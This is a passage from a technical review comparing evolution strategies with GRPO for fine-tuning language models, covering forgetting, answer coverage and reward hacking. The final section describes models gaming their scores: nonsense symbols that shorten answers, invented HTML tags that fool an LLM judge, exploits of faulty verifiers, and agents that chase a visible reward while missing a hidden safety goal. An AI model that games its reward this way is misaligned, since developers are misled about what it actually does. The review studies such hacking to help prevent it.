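Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the random walk that Hoy and colleagues had described, in which the weights drift along directions that don't affect the trained task. They tested this by reducing the drift in two ways, with a larger population and with a method they call anchored weight decay (AWD), which pulls the weights toward the base model after every step.

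Let θ₀ be the base model's weights and θ′ the weights after an ordinary ES update. In the simpler version, AWD sets the new weights to

θ′ − αλ(θ′ − θ₀)

where λ controls the strength of the pull. They used an α of 0.0005 and a λ of 10, so each step removes 0.5% of the distance that every weight has moved from its starting value. A second version subtracts the same small amount, 0.000005, from every weight's displacement and stops at zero.

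The proportional pull puts a ceiling on the random walk because it gets stronger as the weights move away, while the random steps stay the same size:

1. Without AWD, every step adds the same amount to the expected squared drift. Call this amount one unit, so 500 steps give 500 units.
2. AWD multiplies every displacement by 0.995 after each step, and therefore multiplies the squared drift by 0.990.
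3. The squared drift, S, stops growing when the pull removes as much as the next step adds, which means that S = 0.990 × (S + 1). The solution is about 99 units.

After 500 steps, the drift should therefore be √(99/500), or 44%, of what it would have been without AWD. A population of 128 copies should reduce it to 48%. Both figures come from the random-walk formula, and they agree with the measurements by Schweighofer and colleagues, in which the drift with AWD settled at about the same level as with 128 copies.

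AWD also pulls back the weight changes that improve the trained task. The model can still learn because losing those changes lowers its score, and the next updates then restore them. Nothing opposes the pull in directions that don't affect the score.

The changes in accuracy after training the 3-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro | Average of six untrained tasks |
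|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 copies | +45.3 | −9.5 | −8.2 | −6.5 | −5.2 |
| ES, 128 copies | +48.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| ES, 256 copies | +48.4 | −4.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| ES, 30 copies, proportional AWD | +43.8 | −2.5 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| ES, 30 copies, constant AWD | +44.3 | −0.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GRPO | +46.9 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −2.3 | +0.5 |

Both remedies removed most of the average loss, which is good evidence that the random walk causes much of the forgetting. AWD lowered the Countdown score by one or two points and added 1% to 2% to the running time. It also worked on the 3-billion-weight Llama model without retuning λ. On that model, the proportional pull reduced the average loss after Countdown training from 4.4 points to 0.7, and the HellaSwag loss from 12.6 to 2.8. If λ is too large, the pull stops the model from learning the new task.

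A larger population may be practical. On eight H200 GPUs, a Countdown run with 30 copies took about 4 hours, compared with about 20 hours for a GRPO run. If the time grows in proportion to the population, a run with 128 copies would take about 17 hours.

The comparison leaves out two simpler remedies, stopping early and using a smaller step size. If the useful direction never changed during training, the same kind of calculation implies that 500 steps with AWD would make as much useful progress as 183 ordinary steps, with a random drift 9.9 times that of a single step. Stopping ordinary ES at step 183 would give a drift of 13.5 on the same scale. Running it for all 500 steps with a step size 37% as large would make the same progress with a drift of 8.2. In this simplified model, AWD causes less drift than stopping early, but stopping early requires far fewer answers. Using a smaller step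 size causes slightly less drift than AWD and requires no copy of the base model.

Cognizant's summary of this work, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), describes forgetting as "now largely addressed" for reasoning tasks that a program can check. That is a generous reading of experiments with two training tasks, two models and six other benchmarks. Cognizant says the group will next study how such training affects alignment and safety.

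### Held-out tests after mathematics training

Ba and colleagues found little forgetting under ES even without AWD. They tested their three GSM8K-trained models on five other tasks: commonsense questions (CSQA), questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA), Countdown, graduate-level science (GPQA) and short programming problems (MBPP). The distilled model, which they had trained on harder mathematics, took the same tests except HotpotQA. Averaging their results for single answers gives these changes from the base model, in percentage points:

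| Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | +1.1 | +2.7 |

The distilled model's accuracy under ES rose from 24.2% to 28.0% on GPQA, from 62.9% to 63.5% on MBPP and from 37.5% to 38.5% on Countdown, and fell from 46.8% to 46.1% on CSQA. These results show that ES can change nearly every weight without broad forgetting, but GRPO did better on single-answer accuracy for all four models. Ba and colleagues' claim that ES does better on held-out tasks is based on tests in which the model gets many attempts at each problem.

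They suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting, because training on only 200 examples can teach a model the peculiarities of those examples. Overfitting would normally lower accuracy on new Countdown problems as well. In Abdi and colleagues' run, Countdown accuracy levelled off while HellaSwag accuracy fell, which looks more like drift in directions that Countdown doesn't constrain. Schweighofer and colleagues also used 200 examples to train on GSM8K and saw no marked average forgetting under ES.

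### Why gradient methods forget

Gradient training causes forgetting too, and supervised fine-tuning generally causes more of it than reinforcement learning. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured this by teaching models facts about invented authors. They then tested them on HellaSwag, IFEval, MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average change on the four benchmarks:

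| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: other tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| With a small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| With a pull toward the base weights | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| With LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
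| With FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the MMLU accuracy of Prashant and colleagues' Qwen model by 19.6 points, while Hoy and colleagues' closely related Qwen model lost 3.7 points after four tasks with ES. This is not a fair comparison of the methods, because Prashant and colleagues deliberately chose material that the models knew little about. A direct comparison would require training the same model on the same task with both methods.

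The pull toward the base weights, shown in the table, is the gradient counterpart of AWD. It removed less than half of the average loss in the Qwen model, while AWD removed about four fifths of the loss from ES on Countdown. This is probably because gradient training moves the weights mostly where the training examples push them, so there is less random movement to remove.

Prashant and colleagues' method, FINCH, lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. They proved that the forgetting from one small update is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch. A target token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so at the same learning rate the limit is about 3.2 times higher for the less likely token. The actual forgetting may be much smaller than the limit.

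In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Howard Chen and colleagues propose an explanation of why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute GRPO's stability mainly to training on the model's own answers, and less to the KL penalty or the way it calculates advantages. A model rarely writes tokens that it considers very unlikely, whereas a supervised example can contain many of them. Hoy and colleagues' GRPO runs were mostly stable without a KL penalty, which is consistent with this explanation.

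ES also scores answers the model wrote itself, but it forgets more than GRPO. The explanation doesn't apply to ES because GRPO calculates its update from the tokens in those answers, while the ES update consists of noise that the algorithm drew before the model wrote anything.

Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general rule, that forgetting increases with the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. They found that reinforcement learning teaches a given skill with much less divergence than supervised fine-tuning, which would explain why it causes less forgetting. Abdi and colleagues found that the rule held under ES, where HellaSwag accuracy fell as the divergence grew, but they found no relation between accuracy and divergence under GRPO.

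The rule also ranks ES and GRPO incorrectly if it uses divergence on the trained task. In Schweighofer and colleagues' Countdown runs, GRPO changed the model's answers on that task much more than ES did, but ES with 30 copies forgot more. Divergence on the old tasks gives the correct ranking. It was higher for ES with 30 copies than for GRPO, and both AWD and larger populations reduced it to about GRPO's level. This measure is less useful as a warning, because a developer has to know in advance which old abilities to check.

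### Reconciling the results

The studies differ in the number of steps, the population and the step size, and all three affect how far the weights wander. They can be put on one scale by estimating the typical change in a single weight. The estimates below come from the random-walk formula for Schweighofer and colleagues, from the measured drift for Hoy and colleagues, and from the share of small and large changes for Ba and colleagues:

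| ES run | Typical change per weight | Change on untrained tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Schweighofer: Countdown, 256 copies | 0.0007 | +0.3 |
| Ba: GSM8K, three models | 0.0008 | −0.5 to +1.5 |
| Schweighofer: Countdown, 30 copies, proportional AWD | 0.0009 | −1.0 |
| Schweighofer: Countdown, 128 copies | 0.0010 | −0.6 |
| Ba: harder mathematics, distilled model | 0.0012 | +1.1 |
| Hoy: after Countdown | 0.0014 | −0.5 (MMLU) |
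| Schweighofer: Countdown, 30 copies | 0.0020 | −5.2 |
| Hoy: after four tasks | 0.0027 | −3.7 (MMLU) |

The average changes are small and go in both directions up to about 0.0014, and the clear losses come at 0.0020 and above. Abdi and colleagues used the same population, step size and noise scale as the 30-copy run in the table, so their result belongs with it near the bottom of the table. At 300 steps per task, Hoy and colleagues' model would have reached about 0.0047 by the end of the sequence, which fits the larger losses they saw. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether ES causes forgetting therefore comes from differences in how far each group let the weights drift. The models and benchmarks differ from row to row, so the table doesn't establish a safe limit.

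Drift doesn't explain all of the forgetting. With 30 copies and 500 steps, training the 3-billion-weight Qwen model on ProofWriter lowered its scores on earlier abilities by only 1.3 points on average, compared with 5.2 after Countdown, although the weights should have moved equally far. The three Countdown runs also ended with very different HellaSwag scores. A random walk through billions of dimensions covers almost the same distance every time but goes in a different direction, so one run can damage an ability that another preserves.

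Model size explains very little of the disagreement. In Schweighofer and colleagues' experiments, the average loss after Countdown training was 3.2 points at 1.5 billion weights, 5.2 at 3 billion and 3.4 at 7 billion.

The choice of old task matters much more. HellaSwag is one of the benchmarks on which Countdown training with ES lowers scores most. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the HellaSwag score fell by 9.7 points, while ARC-Challenge fell by 4.2, MMLU-Pro fell by 2.8 and GSM8K rose by 4.5. If Abdi and colleagues had tested their model on GSM8K instead, they might have reported that ES improved an earlier ability.

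## The range of answers a model can still give

Fine-tuning can make a model's first answer more accurate but leave it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. In the two studies that compared ES with GRPO and similar reinforcement learning methods on this loss, ES caused less of it, though GRPO usually gave the more accurate first answer. Neither study compared ES with the gradient methods that researchers have since designed to keep a model's answers varied.

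### How the first answer improves while coverage falls

An update that makes rewarded answers more likely must make other answers less likely. On a single problem, this does no harm if those answers are wrong, because raising the chance of success per attempt also raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Pass@k over a set of problems can therefore fall only if the model gets worse at some of them.

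That can happen because the same weights produce the answers to every problem. Suppose a model can approach a problem with algebra or by listing all the cases. Algebra solves problem A, and only listing solves problem B. The base model uses algebra on A half the time and listing on B 5% of the time. Training on many problems like A makes algebra more likely everywhere, including on B:

| | Success on A, per attempt | Success on B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
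|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 90.3% |
| After training | 90% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 53.1% |

Both models almost certainly solve A within 32 attempts. The base model has an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of solving B within 32 attempts, while the trained model has a 6% chance.

GRPO's sampling makes this worse. If GRPO samples eight answers to B from the base model, all eight are wrong 66% of the time, and B then adds nothing to the update. Training on B therefore does little to preserve the method that solves it.

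Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analysed a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They proved that reinforcement learning, run to its limit, keeps only the strategies with the most support from related training problems. If none of those works on a new problem, the model can no longer solve it. To look for this effect in a real model, they compared a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after GRPO training on mathematics. With 16 answers per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers. Some of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new, since a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has a 44% chance of being absent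 from all 16.

### Reinforcement learning with many attempts

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested publicly released models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 kept falling.

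A large k gives a model more chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the successful answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses explain little of the result on these problems.

Training doesn't always narrow the range of answers, though. Cheng and colleagues found that GRPO training on mathematics raised their Qwen model's pass@1 on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The base model rarely succeeded at this task, so it had little coverage to lose. On a set of programming contest problems, coverage rose or fell depending on whether the training data included code.

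### Nine models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights

*Beyond the Best Guess*, by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab, reports the larger comparison of ES with reinforcement learning. They trained six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K, using each method for 500 steps. ES used 32 copies of the model, while GRPO drew eight answers per prompt. ES therefore generated four times as many answers, but the two methods used about the same amount of arithmetic by Ba and colleagues' method of counting.

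On GSM8K, reinforcement learning scored higher at k = 1, the two methods typically tied at about k = 2, and ES scored higher beyond that. With the three Qwen2.5 models, the base model eventually overtook GRPO as k increased, but it didn't overtake ES at any k up to 128, the largest value tested.

For the harder MATH problems, the researchers used ES to train three more models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and compared them with models that other groups had released after reinforcement learning. ES had better pass@k on all three test sets with 7 and 14 billion weights. With 32 billion, it led clearly on Minerva and was about level on the other two. In its own summary of *Beyond the Best Guess*, Cognizant acknowledges that ES is competitive in some of these comparisons but does not win at every k. The released models differ from the ES models in software and settings as well as training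 algorithm, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about the algorithms than the GSM8K results.

The researchers also counted the problems that the 7-billion-weight model gained and lost. A gained problem is one that the base model couldn't solve and the trained model could, and a lost problem is the reverse:

| Test set | Gained: ES | Lost: ES | Gained: reinforcement learning | Lost: reinforcement learning |
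|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of another 128 attempts. Resampling an unchanged model should produce about as many gains as losses, but ES gained 84 problems and lost 24, while reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. These net changes are too large to be only sampling noise, except perhaps for ES on MATH500.

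On more than a quarter of the problems that the model could no longer solve after reinforcement learning, it gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied, so further attempts were more likely to produce a right one.

### Smaller differences, and the two orders of training

Ba and colleagues made the other comparison, using the four models from their tests of forgetting. They trained three on GSM8K for two passes through the data, and the distilled model on DeepScaleR, a harder set of mathematics problems, for one pass. To match the amount of computation, ES used 32 copies of the model and GRPO drew eight answers per prompt. For the GRPO version of the distilled model, they used a released model instead of training one.

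They also split the same number of updates equally between the two methods, once with ES first and once with GRPO first. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@32, in percent. The first three rows are for GSM8K, and the last is an average over four sets of harder mathematics problems:

| Model | Base | GRPO | ES | ES, then GRPO | GRPO, then ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 70.3 / 96.4 | 78.1 / 95.3 | 73.2 / 96.6 | 77.1 / 96.0 | 76.1 / 96.1 |
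| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.7 / 98.1 | 84.7 / 96.4 | 81.6 / 97.9 | 84.1 / 96.2 | 84.1 / 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 91.8 / 98.0 | 92.3 / 97.4 | 91.0 / 98.1 | 92.1 / 98.0 | 92.3 / 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 | 52.3 / 79.2 | 51.6 / 78.2 |

On GSM8K, ES kept the base model's coverage but hardly extended it. It leads GRPO by 0.7 to 1.5 points at 32 attempts, or about 9 to 20 of the 1,319 problems, while GRPO leads by 1.3 to 4.9 points on the first attempt. On the harder mathematics, GRPO raised coverage too. ES leads there by less than a point. Three of the four test sets are small, and on each of them the two methods differ by a single problem.

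Over all six test sets for the three GSM8K-trained models, GRPO fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, while the published figures show ES doing so in 5. Two of the six sets are multiple-choice, where pass@32 means little because random guessing among four options would almost certainly find the right one within 32 tries. A low score there mainly shows that a model keeps repeating one choice. Without those two sets, the counts are 10 of 12 for GRPO and 5 of 12 for ES, so GRPO still loses coverage more often, though ES sometimes loses it too.

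Running ES and GRPO one after the other mostly gave results between those of either method alone, and neither order was clearly better. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, GRPO followed by ES matched GRPO's pass@1 and the base model's pass@32. With the Llama model, ES followed by GRPO was slightly worse than GRPO alone on both measures. The distilled model did best with ES first, but much of the advantage came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. It solved 23 of them within 32 attempts, compared with 20 after GRPO alone and 21 after ES alone.

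### Is sharpening the reason?

Both studies give a similar explanation. GRPO directly raises the probability of each token in a rewarded answer, and can go on doing so until the model almost always gives that answer, which is called sharpening. ES scores whole perturbed models and averages their noise, so no step directly raises the probability of a particular answer's tokens. Ba and colleagues measured how spread out the token probabilities were while training the smaller Qwen model. On science questions outside the training data, the spread shrank substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES.

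Ba and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on differences between the noisy copies. Suppose one copy always fails a problem and another solves it 80% of the time. Trying each copy once solves the problem 80% of the time, while two attempts by a single model with the same average success rate, 40%, solve it 64% of the time. But a user gets only the model at the centre, and the proof extends this advantage of variety to that model only if its success rates are extremely close to those of a score-weighted mixture of the copies. They say this condition can be tested but report no measurement of it, so the proof shows only a possible way for ES to improve coverage.

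How the copies generate their answers may matter as much as the noise in their weights. In the GSM8K runs of both studies, ES used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and greedy decoding finds it, the copy already gets full marks, so raising the probability to 99% adds almost nothing to its score. GRPO samples its answers, so at 60% some are still wrong, and training continues to raise the probability of the right one. Greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because Ba and colleagues sampled the answers when they trained the distilled model with ES, and its coverage still rose slightly.

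When answers are sampled, ES and GRPO also maximize nearly the same thing, the average score, and a model that puts all its probability on one answer per prompt can reach the maximum. ES may only reach that state more slowly. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments with EGGROLL, training for accuracy on a single answer reduced the number of distinct answers, so avoiding backpropagation doesn't guarantee variety.

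### Three other explanations

ES may preserve more because it learns less. In the table above, it gained less than GRPO on the first attempt for every model. A rough correction is to draw a straight line from the base model's results to GRPO's and read off pass@32 where pass@1 equals that of ES. For the smaller Qwen model this gives 96.0%, compared with 96.6% for ES and 95.3% for GRPO. For the Llama model it gives about 97.2%, compared with 97.9% for ES and 96.4% for GRPO. On this estimate, which isn't in the paper, smaller gains explain about half of the difference in coverage. Real training need not follow a straight line, so a better test would compare ES with an earlier saved version of the GRPO model that has the same pass@1. *Beyond the Best Guess* also reports that ES gained more problems than reinforcement learning did, which is evidence that ES does more than preserve what the base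 model could already do.

Sampling temperature might also explain some of GRPO's lost coverage. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens. Both studies sampled every model at 0.6, which removes more variety from a sharpened model. Suppose a problem can be solved only by starting with a token that has a probability of 5%, and one other token has the remaining 95%. At a temperature of 1, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of including the required token at least once. At 0.6, the token's probability falls to 0.7% and that chance falls to 21%. Raising the temperature might therefore restore some of the coverage, though it would also add errors elsewhere in the answers. A fair comparison would use the best temperature for each model and each k.

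The choice of GRPO baseline is harder to dismiss. The GSM8K runs in *Beyond the Best Guess* used GRPO with no KL penalty and the standard limit on each update. Several groups have changed GRPO to prevent narrowing:

- *Back to Basics* (2026) reports more varied solutions and better pass@k than plain GRPO on competition mathematics, with comparable pass@1.
- *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes an added exploration term that kept token probabilities more spread out on GSM8K and harder mathematics.
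- *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gets a similar effect by changing the limit on updates, with average accuracy within 1.5 points of plain GRPO's.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256, but it relies on guidance from a teacher on problems near the edge of the model's ability.

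A wider spread of probabilities isn't enough, because the extra answers may all be wrong, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out. Changing the reinforcement learning method doesn't always work either. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant that loosens the upper limit on updates, and its base model still overtook it. *Beyond the Best Guess* argues that such measures add settings that are hard to tune. That is a reason to prefer ES if it works as well, but the study doesn't compare ES with any method designed to preserve variety. The existing results show only that ES gives better coverage than fairly standard reinforcement learning.

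*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) uses gradient fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, to teach a model to produce solutions different from its earlier ones. This raised pass@100 on programming problems by 7.9 to 12.3 points over the base model, but first attempts became somewhat less accurate, and this loss grew as the chain of solutions got longer.

### When coverage matters to a user

Coverage is most valuable when a user can make many attempts and has an easy, reliable way to recognize a right answer. A programmer can run each candidate against a set of tests, and a mathematician can run each proof through a proof checker. One success in 100 attempts is then enough, but a model that has lost the only workable approach will fail however many attempts it makes.

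Pass@1 matters more than coverage to someone who reads only one answer, and GRPO scored higher on it in Ba and colleagues' experiments. On GSM8K, the Llama model trained with GRPO would answer about three more questions per hundred correctly on the first attempt than the one trained with ES. Coverage also matters little on easy problems that every version of the model solves within a few tries.

Users who can't check answers can sample several and take the most common one. This majority vote fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The evidence is divided on whether ES or reinforcement learning works better with voting. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, ES overtook reinforcement learning on three mathematics benchmarks as the number of votes grew, and on two of them the released reinforcement learning models did worse than their base models. Ba and colleagues compared ES with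 GRPO on GSM8K using 32 votes and found differences of less than a point, with GRPO ahead for two models and ES for one.

A user who has both the trained model and its base model can also split the attempts between them. In the example with problems A and B, 16 attempts from each model would solve 79% of the problems on average, compared with 53% for 32 attempts from the trained model alone and 90% for 32 from the base model alone. Splitting the attempts therefore makes most sense when the user doesn't know in advance which problems the training has made harder.

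## Reward hacking, refusals and other safety behaviour

In mathematics and Countdown, a program checks the model's answer, which leaves little room for cheating. Other scores have loopholes that let a model raise them without doing what the developer wanted. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to this reward hacking than reinforcement learning, and therefore less likely to damage a model's ethical guardrails. They support the claim about reward hacking with one small experiment. No published study appears to have tested refusals, harmful compliance or broader misalignment in a model tuned with ES.

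### Training a model to give short answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only two prompts, "Solve: 3+5=" and a question about whether penguins can fly. The score depended only on how close an answer was in length to the shortest correct answer. For a question about the capital of France, "Tokyo" would get full marks because it has the same number of letters as "Paris".

They ran both methods for 1,000 steps, with 30 noisy copies for ES and 30 answers per prompt for GRPO, and repeated every setting with four random seeds. For GRPO they tried eleven strengths of KL penalty, including zero. ES had no penalty. They then sampled 20 answers to each of eight new questions, such as the number of days in a week, and measured the score and the KL divergence from the base model. On the rescaled score, 1 is a perfect length and 0 is 2,000 characters off. The table shows the settings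 that averaged more than 0.85, with standard deviations between runs:

| Method | KL penalty | Score | KL divergence | Nonsense answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
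| ES, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES didn't, although its score had no term to discourage them. With the larger noise scale, ES matched the score of the best GRPO setting at about half the KL divergence. With the smaller noise scale, it scored slightly lower at about a sixth of the divergence.

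A lower learning rate didn't solve GRPO's problem. Qiu and colleagues did further runs with four learning rates, and at the two lowest the model's answers stayed about as long as before. GRPO passed 0.85 only with the highest rate and a penalty of 0.01 or less, and they write that this combination often broke the model. They didn't test whether a longer run at a lower rate would have worked.

Qiu and colleagues left the hacked models out of the averages and don't say how many there were, so the table doesn't show how often GRPO hacked the score. None of the eight ES runs, which cover two settings, hacked it, but that would happen about 10% of the time even if ES hacked the score in a quarter of all runs. The table also doesn't show how many of the short answers were correct.

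Neither method came close to the maximum score. Answers missed the ideal length by an average of 222 characters at a score of 0.889 and 162 characters at 0.919. Most ES answers scored near the top, so a minority of long answers must account for much of the ES shortfall. More training would have increased the pressure to shorten those answers, and ES might then have started to hack the score.

*Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the September 2025 version of the paper, mentions "a couple of examples" of reward hacking under ES, far fewer than under reinforcement learning. The later version of the paper reports none.

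### The argument from neighbourhoods

Qiu and colleagues explain the result with three premises:

1. A hacked solution is usually narrow, so the sets of weights around it score badly.
2. ES favours wide regions of high scores, because it maximizes the average score of the noisy copies around the current weights. Reinforcement learning maximizes the score of a single set of weights.
3. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, which gives it more chances to come across a hack.

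If all three are true, ES is less likely to find a hack and less likely to settle on one.

The premise about random tokens is plausible for the nonsense symbols. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of producing a stray symbol at each token. About 1% of 100-token answers would then contain one, or 600 of the 60,000 answers in a run that used both prompts at every step. If the symbol tends to cut the answer short, the answer scores well and GRPO makes the symbol more likely. All the ES runs used greedy decoding, so an ES copy produces the symbol only if its noise makes that symbol the most probable token. The experiment therefore can't show whether this protection comes from greedy decoding or from the search in weight space.

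Noise in the weights can also produce copies that hack the score. If one noisy copy in 1,000 did so, a run of 1,000 steps with 30 copies per step would include about 30 such copies. When one copy out of 30 scores much higher than the rest, the update moves the weights about 9% of the way toward it at these settings. Whether these moves add up depends on how similar the hacked copies are.

ES has a limited bias towards wide regions. Averaging over noisy copies lowers the score at a peak by about σ²/2 times the total curvature. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.90 and a hack scores 1.00. With σ at 0.001, the honest solution has the higher averaged score only if the hack's total curvature is greater by more than 200,000. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 0.00003 per weight on average, so a hack could easily be that much sharper. It could also be no sharper, and then the hack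 would have the higher averaged score.

Honest solutions can be narrow too. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku runs, ES kept improving the model even when nearly all the noisy copies scored worse than it did. The argument therefore holds only if hacks are much narrower than honest solutions.

Commenters on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* argued that a large difference in reward hacking would be surprising, because ES estimates the gradient of an average score, much as reinforcement learning does. One conceded that ES with larger noise might settle in wider regions, but saw no general reason for hacks to be more brittle than other solutions. Whether an answer is honest or a hack depends on what the developer intended, and the score contains no information about that.

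### Evidence that some hacks are narrow

The best support for the premise about narrow hacks comes from gradient training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in an inaccurate score. They penalised the size of the gradient, which steers training toward flatter regions.

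In one experiment, they trained models on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. A second language model with 1.5 billion weights judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, even though it could see the correct solution. Without any penalty, a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Its judged score rose sharply while its real accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient grew larger just as the hacking began. The table gives real accuracy after training:

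| Training | 0.5 billion weights, scored by a program | 0.5 billion, scored by the judge | 1.5 billion, scored by a program | 1.5 billion, scored by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Training on the judge's scores without a penalty almost completely ruined the larger model, and the gradient penalty prevented this better than the KL penalty did. The gradient penalty also helped when a program did the scoring, as the smaller model then optimised less for the easy points for correct formatting and more for the answer.

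Ackermann and colleagues also measured sharpness in a way that resembles an ES step. While training a 1-billion-weight model to summarize Reddit posts, they tried 32 random perturbations of its weights and recorded the largest drop in score. When sharpness fell, the reward model that supplied the scores also became more accurate on the trained model's answers. The neighbourhood argument depends on this link between flat regions and trustworthy scores.

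But a gradient penalty differs from ES, and it may favour flatness more strongly than noise with a σ of 0.001 does. The theory also assumes that the true quality of an answer changes smoothly between similar answers, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one digit can make an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could cause reward hacking if a score has flat but incorrect peaks, though they did not see this in their experiments.

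### Hacks that would survive noise

Some reward hacks are already common in a model's answers before training, so the training method doesn't have to search for them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO training with a faulty checking program. Before training, the program accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After training, it accepted 99.4%, although only 2.2% were correct. All five runs showed the same pattern.

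The starting model therefore already gave wrong answers that passed the check 39% of the time. Behaviour that common would probably persist in most noisy copies, and the copies that showed it most often would score best. ES should then strengthen it too, although this is an inference from how the update works.

A hack can also be a simple change in the type of answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes reward hacking in legal reasoning as a switch to abstaining, rather than a plain loss of ability. Abstaining from every question doesn't depend on fine details of the answer, so this hack too might survive small changes to the weights.

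Searching over a wider spread of noisy copies does not protect against a score that is wrong everywhere. If a judge adds a point to every answer that sounds confident, averaging over the copies leaves that bias in place. The short-answer score had the same problem, because it rated "Paris" and "Tokyo" equally. If the ES model gave correct answers, it was because the base model could already produce them and the score did not reward changing them.

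*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests models in gridworlds, simple simulated environments with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. Advanced models earned high visible rewards while missing the hidden goal, even without training on the task. Training directly on the visible reward raised that reward but didn't improve performance on the hidden goal, and sometimes made it worse. ES and GRPO differ mainly in exploration and credit assignment, and the paper suggests that improving these may not be enough to solve the problem.

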